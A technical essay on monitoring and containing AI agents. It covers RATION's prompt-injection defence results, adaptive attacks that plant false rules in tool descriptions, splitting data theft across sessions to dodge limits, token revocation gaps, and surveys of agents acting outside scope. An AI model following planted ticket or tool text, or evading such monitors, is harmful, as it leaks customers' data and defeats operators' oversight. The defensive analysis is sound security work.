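Each cell shows the agent's figure without a defence on the left and with RATION on the right. Agents completed more tasks under attack with RATION, presumably because they spent less effort on the attacker's instructions. The five-point drop on AgentDyn without attacks is within the margin of error of about 12 points.

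The comparison included 13 other defences. Some repeat the user's request to the model or search for injected text, while others restrict tools or isolate untrusted content. None had both a lower attack success rate and higher task completion than RATION on any benchmark. On DTap, a defence that limits the agent to a preselected set of tools reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, four defences had a lower attack success rate than RATION's 1.4%, but with each of them the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks under attack.

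The very low rates on AgentDyn and AgentDojo were measured on an older model, GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, which Du and colleagues used for DTap, resisted almost all the attacks on those two benchmarks without any defence. DTap is therefore the better guide to what RATION adds to a newer model. On DTap, RATION failed to stop more than two-fifths of the attacks that succeeded without it.

RATION's effect on DTap also varied by field. In customer service, the closest match to the support agent, successful attacks fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In programming they fell from 69.7% to 35.3%, and in medicine only from 48.5% to 39.4%.

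### Which rules made the difference

Du and colleagues added the rules one group at a time, using DTap's telecom tasks and AgentDyn. The table shows the share of successful attacks after each addition:

| Rules in use | DTap telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Permitted values and limits per call | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus total limits from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% |
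| Plus behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Rules that judge one call at a time account for 93% of the improvement on the telecom tasks and 66% on AgentDyn. The behavioural thresholds prevented no additional telecom attacks. On AgentDyn they stopped some, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The thresholds were added last, which puts them at a disadvantage because they get credit only for attacks that every other rule missed.

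Changing the thresholds from the 95th percentile of past runs to the 80th percentile or the maximum also had little effect, shifting attack success by less than half a percentage point. These results support limits taken from a clear request more strongly than learned totals. The support agent's routine tickets seldom include such a request from a trusted person, so its operator might have to rely more on the weaker learned totals.

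Du and colleagues make a stronger case for cumulative limits with tasks in which a web page is missing. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 responded unsafely in 10 of 12 such tasks (83.3%), mostly by trying web addresses that the user hadn't asked for. With RATION, it did so in none of them. But they don't report which rules were responsible, and restricting the model to the address named in the request might have been enough. With only 12 tasks, the true rate of unsafe responses with RATION could be as high as about 22%.

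### How often harmless runs exceed a threshold

If new runs resemble past ones, between 5% and 15% of benign runs will exceed at least one of RATION's three 95th-percentile thresholds. The share is 5% if the same runs exceed all three and 15% if no run exceeds more than one. If the three quantities were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. It is probably lower than that, because a run with more calls usually uses more tokens.

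For the support agent, this means 5 to 15 interruptions of harmless sessions a day. In RATION's tests, an interruption only made the agent reconsider, and the completion rate on DTap barely changed, which suggests that agents usually carried on successfully. Du and colleagues expect that in everyday use the software will ask a person instead. An operator who wants fewer questions could use the 99th percentile, which would reduce the range to 1–3%.

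Categories with little history can cause more interruptions. With fewer than 20 past runs, RATION sets each threshold at the highest value seen so far. After nine past runs, the tenth benign run has a one in 10 chance of exceeding a given threshold. With three thresholds, 10–30% of benign runs would exceed at least one.

If a company has no past runs, it can generate artificial requests and record how the agent handles them. Policies built this way stopped almost as many attacks in the tests. But on ASB, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%, so realistic examples seem to matter more for completing tasks than for stopping attacks.

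### Attacks designed for RATION

An attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. Du and colleagues let two automated attackers try up to 200 times per telecom task, with feedback after each attempt. The share of successful attacks rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one attacker and to 15.7% with the other.

All these successful attacks altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to a description. The agent looked up the correct bill of $75.89 but told the user they owed $80. Every tool call followed the rules, and RATION doesn't check the agent's final answer. When the researchers repeated the attacks, restoring the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

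A failure in the preparation stage can also weaken the defence. If the language model twice fails to choose a valid category, RATION continues the task under the loosest policy available, which permits all tools, uses the highest thresholds from any category, and applies no limits from the request. AgentTrust sends a call for review when an internal error occurs, which would be safer for an agent with access to customer data.

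How well limits on calls work also depends on how the tools are designed. A rule can check the recipient of send_email because the tool has a separate field for it, but rules can check much less when a tool accepts any shell command.

### Where a session begins and ends

Adding up risk requires deciding when to reset the total to zero. In RATION, a run lasts from the user's request until the agent completes the task or something stops it. That definition is easy to apply in a benchmark, where every task is separate, but harder to apply to a support ticket, which may stay open for a week while the customer and the agent exchange messages.

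If every message starts a new session, an attacker can split the work across several messages. Four messages that each cause three customer reads produce the same 12 reads as session A, but no session exceeds the 95th percentile. If the count covers the whole ticket, the fourth read exceeds that threshold. But if the count covered everything the agent does, it would never reset, and a continuously running agent would eventually exceed any fixed limit through ordinary work.

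Counting by ticket therefore seems reasonable for the support agent, as long as the company's system assigns the ticket number. An agent that could choose its own session identifier could reset its count at any time. Calls by sub-agents should also count towards the ticket that caused them, or the main agent could avoid the limit by dividing the reads among sub-agents.

The software also has to keep the count for as long as the ticket is open. AgentTrust keeps its session history in memory, so restarting the program could erase it unless the operator saves it elsewhere. OpenAgentFlow's checkpoint has limited memory, so a long session could push out the record of an early read before the agent sends the data.

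No choice of boundary for single tasks would catch case B, which is spread over 40 separate tasks.

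## Scoring risk by credential, tool and agent identity

The thief in case B reads only three customer records per session, so a score that resets at the end of each session stays low. To catch the theft, the operator needs to score something that lasts longer than a session, such as a credential, a tool server or the agent's own account. Some of these scores measure how much harm an agent could do, and change only when someone changes its tools or duties. Others measure how suspicious its recent activity has been, and can change every day.

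### Weighing an agent's tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for the harm that a financial institution's agents could do. It gives each of an agent's tools a severity weight:

| What the tool does | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | a query to the company's data warehouse |
| Reads from an outside API | 1 | a market data feed |
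| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | a draft document |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 | a wire transfer |

The simplest formula adds these weights to the product of two ratings. Impact, *I*, runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm that a wrong output could cause. Autonomy, *A*, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. If *n*ₛ is the number of tools with weight *w*ₛ, then:

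plain score = *I* × *A* + Σ *w*ₛ*n*ₛ

This formula overrates agents with many harmless tools. In one of the paper's examples, a document-indexing agent has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. Its plain score is 2 + (60 × 0.5) = 32. An invented payment agent with an impact of 8, an autonomy of 3 and a single tool that makes wire transfers has a plain score of 24 + 5 = 29, so the formula ranks it below the indexing agent.

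Narayanan and Nagaraj replace the plain sum with a bounded score:

*T* = the smaller of Σ *w*ₛ*n*ₛ and 20

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The indexing agent now scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 20) = 9.2, and the payment agent scores (0.6 × 24) + (0.4 × 5) = 16.4, out of a possible 38. Tier 1, the most serious, covers scores of 28.5 and above. Tier 2 covers scores from 15.2 to just below 28.5, and tier 3 covers the rest. The payment agent is therefore in tier 2 and the indexing agent in tier 3.

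The cap of 20 alone would correct this ranking. If the plain formula used the capped tool score, the indexing agent would get 2 + 20 = 22 and the payment agent would still get 29. The new formula also gives the tools less weight than impact and autonomy, which makes the impact rating very influential. The business owner assigns that rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate has to countersign it.

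Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim, incorrectly, that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 has 12.6 points before counting tools, and 13 tools that only read internal data would be enough to move it from tier 3 to tier 2, which starts at 15.2. The claim does hold for an agent with very low impact and autonomy, since tools add at most 8 points. The tests used a simulated inventory of 17 agents, so they don't show how well the weights or the cap would suit a real company.

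The support agent's two search and read tools count 0.5 each, update_ticket counts 2.5, and send_email counts 5 because nobody can reliably recall an email. The total is 8.5. If the operator rates the agent's impact at 6 and its autonomy at 4, the agent scores 17.8 and belongs in tier 2.

The agent would score 17.8 in session A, session C and case B, because the formula counts the tools an agent has, not the calls it makes. The operator can use the score to decide how closely to monitor the agent, but not to detect an attack. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep a separate status for each agent, which records whether it has failed a test or depends on an agent that has. Only this status can take an agent offline, because if a high tier could do so, the most important agents would never run.

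### Microsoft's six detections for agents

Microsoft Entra is an identity provider whose ID Protection service learns what is normal for each agent and flags suspicious activity. Microsoft lists six detections, mostly for sign-ins and attempts to access resources.

"Unfamiliar resource access" means an agent tried to use a resource it doesn't usually use. It could flag the support agent's account for requesting access to the payroll system. It wouldn't flag session A or case B, because the agent uses the customer database every day.

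A "sign-in spike" means that an agent signs in more often than usual. If the support agent signs in once per session, case B raises the day's total from 100 to 140, which may or may not trigger the detection. A thief whose stolen token is still valid may not need to sign in at all.

A "failed access attempt" means the agent tried to reach a resource it isn't authorised to use. According to Microsoft, this can indicate that an attacker is trying a stolen token on other resources. The detection is most useful when permissions are narrow. The support agent's credential covers every customer record, so the thief in case B triggers no failed access attempts.

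"Sign-in by risky user" applies to delegated access and flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account Microsoft already considers risky. If someone stole the support lead's password and used it to direct an agent, the agent's risk could rise even though its own behaviour was normal.

An administrator marks an agent "confirmed compromised" when they decide, after an investigation, that an attacker controls it.

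The last detection, "Microsoft Entra threat intelligence", flags activity that matches known attack patterns from Microsoft's own and outside sources. This is misuse detection, so it only works on patterns someone has already identified.

None of the six descriptions includes how many records an agent reads or what a tool response contains. Session A would probably trigger none of them, and case B would trigger one only if the thief's sign-ins or connections looked unusual.

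### How a risk level can block access

Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* explains that each detection contributes to a risk level of low, medium or high. The list of detections doesn't include weights, so an administrator can't use it to work out how many sign-in spikes would make an agent high-risk.

An administrator can also set the risk level by hand. Confirming a compromise raises it to high. An administrator who marks the agent as safe clears the level and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk is for activity that was harmless this time but that the system should still flag in future. For example, if a product recall doubled the support agent's work for a day, dismissing the alert would be better than marking the agent safe, because a thief could later cause a similar rise.

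The risk level blocks access only if the organisation has a policy for it in Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether an account may have an access token. Conditional Access checks its policies each time Entra issues or refreshes a token. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, a policy for an agent using its own identity can use only the risk level as a condition and can respond only by blocking. The agent can't regain access by passing an extra login check, as a person could.

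Microsoft provides a ready-made policy that blocks high-risk agents, and advises organisations to check that it is on. Microsoft warns that without a policy, a compromised agent could keep its access indefinitely, even after ID Protection has flagged it.

Conditional Access also covers only resources that Entra protects. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that bypasses Entra by using an API key. If the support agent's database accepted such a key, a thief with the key could keep reading records while Entra rated the agent high-risk.

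### Delegated access and recent changes

The policy that applies depends on whose name is on the access token. Microsoft distinguishes three cases:

| How the agent gets access | Whom the token represents | Policy needed |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | the user | one for users |
| As itself | the agent identity | one for agent identities |
| Through a user account of its own, for example with a mailbox | the agent's user account | one for agents' user accounts |

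A policy for all users doesn't cover the agents' user accounts, and neither does a policy for agent identities. An organisation with all three kinds of access therefore needs a separate policy for each.

If an agent signs in on behalf of a risky user, the agent's own risk level can rise, but a policy that blocks risky agents doesn't apply to this delegated access. The organisation needs a policy for the user instead. Microsoft recommends several, including one that requires risky users to secure their accounts. Such a policy may not help if planted text hijacks an agent acting for a user whose account looks normal.

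Since May 2026, Microsoft has clarified the rule on delegated access in its documentation, but the changes haven't closed this gap. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent list of those changes, records a new statement that selecting an agent identity in a policy doesn't cover access on behalf of a user.

In August, Microsoft began to require an Agent 365 licence for Conditional Access policies that cover agents, according to *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026). Microsoft now lists two options for policies that use an agent's risk level: the Microsoft 365 E7 plan, or Agent 365 together with Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5. In September, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in its Copilot Studio to Entra agent identities, so these policies can now cover more agents.

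The detections still appear to run only offline, meaning Microsoft calculates the risk after the sign-in. Microsoft labels all six as offline, and the independent list, which may be incomplete, includes no move to faster detection. Microsoft's documented log format for agent risk events has values for "realtime" and "nearRealtime", so it allows for faster detections, but that isn't evidence that any exist.

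### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies by using the access of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries, without controlling the agent itself. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, through OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a password.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the theft to a group that Google tracks as UNC6395. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes two of the analysts. Tyler McLellan said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Austin Larsen said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, whereas Salesforce referred only to a "small number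 of customers".

The attackers first counted the records in the tables for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They also retrieved details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. They used a Python program to automate the work for each organisation. They then copied the data to their own servers and searched it for passwords and for keys to Amazon Web Services and Snowflake, which could give them access to other systems.

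The activity in Salesforce began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and according to CyberScoop the attacks stopped.

On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues added that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the platform as possibly compromised. A company that monitored only its Salesforce connection would have had no direct evidence about the email tokens.

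The attackers' program called Salesforce directly, so Drift's model didn't choose the queries. No detector could have found the theft by examining the agent's conversations. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs, which survived even though the attackers deleted their query jobs.

Some of that evidence was conspicuous. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and the other two belonged to cloud providers. A sales integration has little reason to use Tor. The program also identified itself under names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", but this is weaker evidence because a more careful thief could have copied the name that Drift normally used.

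A baseline for the Drift connection could therefore have flagged the new client, the new addresses and the bulk queries without any information about the agent's model. Salesforce also had an advantage over its customers because it could compare many of them at once. A new client name at one company may be an upgrade, but the same name appearing on Drift connections at many companies within days is worth investigating.

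### Solving case B

In case B, none of the thief's 40 sessions exceeds three customer reads, the support agent's 95th percentile. But together they raise the credential's daily reads from 120 to 240, a z-score of 8. The usual alert threshold is a z-score of 3, or 165 reads.

An alert at 165 reads could still come late in the day. If the agent and the thief both read at a steady pace around the clock, the total passes 165 at about 4:30 p.m., after the thief has read about 83 records. Comparing the running total with the usual total by that hour would be faster. If the hours vary independently, the z-score after *h* hours is 8 × √(*h*/24), which passes 3 in less than three and a half hours, when the thief has about 17 records. Detection would probably take longer in real traffic, because a busy morning often leads to a busy afternoon. Checking every hour also gives harmless days more chances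 to cause a false alarm.

The z-score shows that the volume is unusual but not that anyone has stolen the credential, since a product recall could also double the number of reads. To distinguish the two, the operator can divide customer reads by tickets handled. If each ordinary session handles one ticket, this ratio is usually 1.2. It stays at 1.2 in a recall that brings in 200 tickets and 240 reads, but rises to 2.4 in case B because the thief's sessions have no tickets. The operator can then check whether the extra reads came from an unfamiliar program or address, as in the Drift theft.

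A more patient thief could run 10 sessions a day, adding 30 reads and raising the daily average to 150. This would stay under the daily threshold on most days and still collect the same 120 records in four days. Weekly totals make this harder to sustain. The support agent averages 840 reads a week, with a standard deviation of about 40 if the days vary independently, so seven days at 30 extra reads would give a z-score of about 5.3.

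Sharing a credential makes theft harder to detect. If five agents with the support agent's habits shared one, their combined total would average 600 reads a day with a standard deviation of about 34, again assuming independence, so the same 120 extra reads would give a z-score of only 3.6. With 10 agents, the z-score would be 2.5 and would not trigger an alert. Giving each agent its own credential therefore makes the baseline more sensitive and the logs easier to interpret.

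If one agent has several credentials for the same data, a thief could divide the reads among them, so the operator needs a total for the agent identity across all its credentials. A total for each tool server can also help. If a supplier altered a tool to secretly copy data, each agent's traffic might change only slightly while the server's outgoing traffic rose noticeably.

### The four units compared

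Risk can build up at four levels, and the best place to calculate each score depends on who has the records:

| Unit | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost | Who can calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | one dangerous call, such as session A's email to an outside address | harm spread over ordinary calls | a check on every call, each with a chance of a false alarm | the agent framework, the tool gateway or the service called |
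| Session | many reads for one task, or data passing from one tool to another | work divided among sessions, as in case B | stored history, reliable session identifiers and interruptions to harmless work such as session C | the agent framework, or a gateway that can link the calls |
| Access point | unusual volume, clients or addresses, as in case B and the Drift theft | small thefts within a large total, and the reason for a call | a baseline for each credential or server, and separate credentials for agents | the service called, or a gateway for the calls it relays |
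| Agent identity | unusual sign-ins, or activity spread over several credentials | delegated access logged only under a user's name, and harm that looks like the agent's usual work | linking records from several systems, and stopping all the agent's work if a block is a mistake | the identity provider for sign-ins, or a security team that collects the services' logs |

The support agent's operator would need at least two of these units, because a session score can flag A and a credential score can flag B. Running all four produces more alerts, but several may come from the same events. In session A, the same 12 customer reads raise the running total of action scores and exceed the session's threshold, so the two alerts are only one piece of evidence.

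Counting two alerts as separate evidence when one repeats the other can greatly exaggerate the risk. An alert multiplies the odds of harm by *d*/*f*, where *d* is the share of harmful sessions that trigger it and *f* is the share of harmless ones. With the earlier figures of one harmful session in 10,000, *d* = 90% and *f* = 1%, one alert raises the probability of harm to only about 0.9%, but two independent alerts raise it to about 45%. If the second alert repeats the first, the probability stays at about 0.9%.

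Most cases fall somewhere in between. The operator can measure the overlap by counting how often the two alerts occur together in harmless sessions. Suppose the second alert occurs in half of the harmless sessions that triggered the first, and still occurs in 90% of the harmful ones. It then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability from 0.9% to about 1.6%.

If there is too little data to measure this, the operator can group alerts by the evidence behind them and keep only the highest score in each group. For session A, the number of reads would be one group, the outside address another, and the planted text a third. Session C would have only one group, the number of reads. Case B would have a group for the daily volume and, if the thief used a different program, another for the unfamiliar connection.

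Double counting occurs easily. For example, Narayanan and Nagaraj's method adds 15 points to an agent's score for each failed agent it depends on, directly or indirectly, and 5 for each blocked one. In their simulation, one agent fails and the method blocks six others. One of the six, a reporting agent, depends on the failed agent and on two of the other blocked ones, so the single failure adds 25 points to its score, raising it from 4.8 to 29.8. They use this total only to indicate severity. The method blocks an agent if any agent further up the chain has failed, so the number of paths back to the failure does not affect blocking.

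Microsoft combines evidence about human accounts by evaluating signals from several security products within the same time window, according to *Microsoft Entra ID Protection*, another independent list of documentation changes. The shared window helps link related events, but two products that report the same sign-in provide only one piece of evidence. Similarly, if a security team added the user's risk to the agent's after Entra's "sign-in by risky user" detection, it would count the user's stolen password twice.

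Scores that last for weeks can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a false alarm on Monday raises the support agent's identity score, and the higher score helps trigger another session alert on Tuesday, which raises the identity score again. The agent could be blocked because of one strange but harmless session. To prevent this, the operator can calculate the identity score from the original events instead of from earlier alerts, and count each event only once.

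## When the check runs and what can be done with an alert

Suppose the 14 calls in session A start about three seconds apart, so that the whole session takes 40 seconds. What an alert can still prevent depends on when it arrives:

| Time | What happens | What a defender can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the search returns the ticket with the planted text | all 12 customer reads and the email |
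| 12 s | the agent proposes its fourth read, one more than the 95th percentile | nine reads and the email |
| 37 s | the agent proposes its last read | one read and the email |
| 40 s | the agent proposes the email | the email |
| 41 s | the mail system has accepted the email | repeat attacks, and some misuse of the records |
| 30 min | a reviewer opens the finished session | the same, but the recipient has had half an hour to copy the records |

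### Before, during and after a call

An inline check runs before a tool call and can stop it. It can use the session so far and the arguments of the proposed call, but not the call's response or anything the agent does later. A check on the fourth customer read can't determine whether the records will go to an attacker or to the support lead, because the recipient's address first appears in the arguments of the later email call.

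The agent has to wait for each inline check. If a language model takes two seconds to judge a call, checking all 14 calls would lengthen session A from 40 seconds to 68, while checking only the email would add two seconds. Fast fixed rules therefore make sense for most calls, with slower checks saved for those that are hard to undo. The operator also has to decide what happens if a check fails. Letting a search through unchecked is a small risk, but an email should wait until the check works again.

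A review during the session checks copies of the calls while the agent keeps working, so it adds no delay, but it can prevent harm only if it finishes in time. If the fourth customer read triggers a review that takes 10 seconds, the software can pause session A after seven reads, whereas a 30-second review would finish after the email had been sent.

A review after the session can draw on the most evidence, because it can cover the whole session, compare it with others, and include a phone call to the support lead. OpenAI's monitor reviews finished sessions within 30 minutes, which is too late to stop session A's email but early enough to limit slower harm. For example, a review soon after the coding assistant's first password leak could have prevented most of the later ones.

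### From a log entry to a disabled agent

The table lists possible responses, roughly from mildest to strongest. The order isn't strict, since removing a tool from all of an agent's sessions can be more disruptive than pausing one session.

| Response | Effect | How to undo it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the call | the call goes ahead, with a note for reviewers | nothing to undo | storage and perhaps a reviewer's time |
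| Ask the agent to reconsider | the agent may drop the call | the agent proposes it again | a few seconds and some tokens |
| Ask a person | the call waits for an answer | the person approves it | a late task and an interruption |
| Remove a tool | the agent can't make that kind of call | restore the tool | every task that needs the tool stalls |
| Pause the session | all its calls stop | resume, if its tokens and data are still current | one late task |
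| Revoke credentials | everyone using them loses access, eventually | issue and install new ones | every session that uses them stops |
| Disable the agent | no session can run or start | re-enable the agent and restart its work | all its work stops, along with work that depends on it |

When a call exceeds a learned threshold, RATION asks the agent to reconsider. This takes little compute. It probably works better on an agent that has drifted from its task than on a hijacked one, because the hijacked agent's history still contains the planted instruction.

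Asking a person works only if the question contains the relevant facts, as in "Send 12 customers' records to an address that isn't on the ticket?" People tend to say yes quickly to "Allow send_email?" If the support agent asked about every email, someone might have to answer 100 questions a day and would soon stop reading them. Asking only about sessions above the 95th percentile for customer reads would reduce that to about five a day. Some would come at night, when nobody may be there to answer, so the operator needs a default. Holding an email to an outside address until morning is usually better than sending it without an answer.

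Data can still leak through other tools after one is removed. Without send_email, the agent in session A could still paste the records into the ticket with update_ticket, and the attacker could read them there if customers can see their own tickets. The tool gateway or the service also has to enforce the removal, because deleting a tool from the agent's own list wouldn't affect the thief in case B, who uses a separate program.

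Pausing an agent works well when it malfunctions. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* quotes Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells agent controls, as saying that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a costly loop than carrying out an attack. He compares shutting down a whole system of agents to closing a factory because one machine has a fault. Revoking a looping agent's credentials would cause more disruption than pausing it, with no gain in safety.

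An attack may need several responses at once. AWS warns against stopping an agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent can then restart with the same identity and permissions. New credentials alone wouldn't fix session A, because if the planted ticket stays in the queue, the next session could read it and follow the same instructions.

Re-enabling an account can also take longer than disabling it. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, which describes user accounts, says that an account re-enabled right after being disabled typically takes 15 minutes to work again in SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange.

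### Why a revoked credential may keep working

In case B, the thief may keep reading records after the operator has revoked the agent's credential. Many services accept an access token, a signed piece of text that records whom it represents, what it allows and when it expires. The service verifies the signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer whether the token is still valid.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which reports tests by the security firm ERNW, explains that when an administrator revokes a user's sessions in Entra, this cancels only refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. An attacker who already has an access token can normally use it until it expires, up to 90 minutes later. Ninety minutes would be enough time for seven or eight more records at case B's pace of five an hour, or about 1,750 at session A's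 pace.

Services could check each token with its issuer at every request, but Microsoft considers the extra traffic excessive. The company also tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. A standard command for revoking tokens notifies only the issuer, so it doesn't help when a service doesn't check with the issuer.

In continuous access evaluation, the issuer tells services when something important happens, such as an administrator disabling an account. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced three final standards for this kind of exchange. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send security events to one another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, and RISC defines events about account security. On its specifications page, *Shared Signals Working Group*, the Foundation describes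 CAEP as covering "human or robotic users", which should include agents.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, defines three uses: revoking sessions, reporting changed credentials and reporting devices that no longer meet security rules. A conforming product needs to support only one of them, so it may be unable to pass on a revocation. Services may also request events at intervals, and a long interval delays the revocation.

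Microsoft aims for near real time in its own implementation but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. In ERNW's tests, SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a revoked user token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. The testers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these times are rough.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW checked tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found that 33 supported continuous evaluation. Azure Key Vault and Azure Storage, where an agent might well keep secrets and files, showed no sign of support. Even at a service that supports it, a token responds to these events only if the program requests that kind of token, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary one.

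Continuous access evaluation is more limited still for software accounts. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general API for Microsoft 365 data. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the account, or when Entra rates it high-risk. It excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure handles. Microsoft lists the accounts of companies' own applications as supported but doesn't mention agent identities.

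Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that marking an application's account as compromised also triggers revocation if the token contains the required field. Without that field, the administrator has to wait 60 to 90 minutes for the token to expire. An operator can decode an agent's token to check for the field before any incident.

Tokens that respond to these events can also last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the events to end access early. Only seven of the 33 resources in ERNW's tests issued such long-lived tokens. A thief who steals one without triggering any of the listed events could have access for more than a day. Insinuator recommends setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access, which brings the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes.

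Changes to permissions can take effect more slowly than token revocation. Services such as Exchange and SharePoint keep their own copies of some access rules, and Microsoft warns that changes to group membership or Conditional Access policies can take up to a day to reach them, so removing an agent from a group is a poor way to stop it in an emergency.

Revocation also covers only the credentials someone thinks to revoke. If an agent has read a file of passwords, cancelling the agent's own account leaves those passwords valid. The investigator has to list every secret the agent could read, not only those it used.

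Agents that start other agents raise the same difficulty. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may hold independent credentials, so disabling the main agent could leave them running. An operator can record which agent started which. The operator can then stop the main agent first, so it can't start replacements, and the sub-agents immediately after.

### What to save before isolation

Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence that exists only in its memory. AWS therefore recommends an automated quarantine that first saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage. It then attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role (the AWS identity that holds its permissions), but keeps the role for investigators to examine. Finally, it notifies other workflows that the agent is in quarantine, so they can switch to a fallback instead of failing. For the support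 agent, the fallback could be to send new tickets to employees.

For session A, the saved state should include the conversation history, the email waiting to go out and a list of any sub-agents. The operator should also copy the ticket, since its author may be able to edit or delete it, and record the versions of the model, prompt and tool descriptions. The saved state will contain 12 customers' records, so it needs the same protection as the customer database.

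Saving evidence first gives a hijacked agent more time to act. If the copy takes 20 seconds, the agent in session A could read another six records. Where the agent framework allows it, pausing the session before copying would prevent this without losing the memory. In case B, the thief's program runs elsewhere and the agent's memory contains nothing about the theft, so the operator can revoke the credential immediately and get the evidence from the customer database's logs.

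AWS also recommends requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return to service, and testing the whole procedure every quarter. A test should include trying an old token after revocation, because services may still accept it even after the identity provider returns a success message.

### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Few organisations appear to block agents automatically. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of IT and security professionals, 38% said that actions taken "when agents exceed their scope" require human approval, 24% said they must be logged, and 11% said their organisation blocks them automatically. The press release paraphrases the question and does not report what the other 27% answered.

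The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 418 responses from organisations of various sizes and locations. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's researchers analysed the answers. The 11% is about 46 people, who were describing their organisations' policies rather than the results of tests.

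PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* states that most companies have no automatic way to stop a misbehaving agent, but the survey figures it then cites don't quite support that. The published wording, "requires human approval", is ambiguous. If it means that software holds the action until someone answers, then 49% of respondents stop it at least temporarily. If it means that someone signs off later, the article's claim is closer to the truth.

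Other survey answers suggest that many organisations would be too slow for session A. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the page for the full survey report, describes monitoring as largely periodic, at 59%. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which covers a separate survey of 445 professionals, reports that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours or even days. Zenity, an agent security company, paid for that survey.

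### Which alerts justify automatic action

Whether software should act without a person depends on how often the alert is right and how much a mistake costs. If *p* is the alert's precision, *H* is the harm that the response would prevent and *C* is the cost of a false alarm, automatic action is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the detector that raised about 111 false alarms for each real one held an email for five minutes at every alert, the false alarms would add about nine hours of delay per real catch, spread over 111 emails. Most companies would accept that delay to keep 12 customers' records from a thief. If every alert instead disabled the agent for two hours, the false alarms would take it offline for 222 hours, or more than nine days, per real catch. The same score can therefore be strong enough to justify a hold but far too weak to justify a shutdown.

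Calls that contradict something the company already knows are the strongest candidates for automatic blocking. One example is an email from a ticket session to an address that belongs to neither the customer nor an employee. The software can hold that call without deciding whether the agent is hijacked, and it would let session C through.

Unusual counts should normally only start an investigation, since an outage or a product recall can also produce them. A language model's verdict on the text is enough to justify holding a risky tool call but not disabling an agent, because the model can be wrong or manipulated. Entra's offline risk scores arrive too late for session A.

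Independent evidence can justify a stronger response. In case B, the high daily total, the reads without tickets and an unfamiliar program would together give the operator good reason to revoke the credential automatically, especially if the real agent can get a new one within minutes, since a false alarm would then cause little disruption.

The main argument for automatic blocking is speed, since nobody can investigate session A in 40 seconds. The argument against it is that many violations do little damage. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, in which 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% reported a measurable effect on the business. The figures are for companies rather than individual actions, and some harm may have gone unnoticed. Still, blocking every out-of-scope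 action would probably stop a lot of harmless work.

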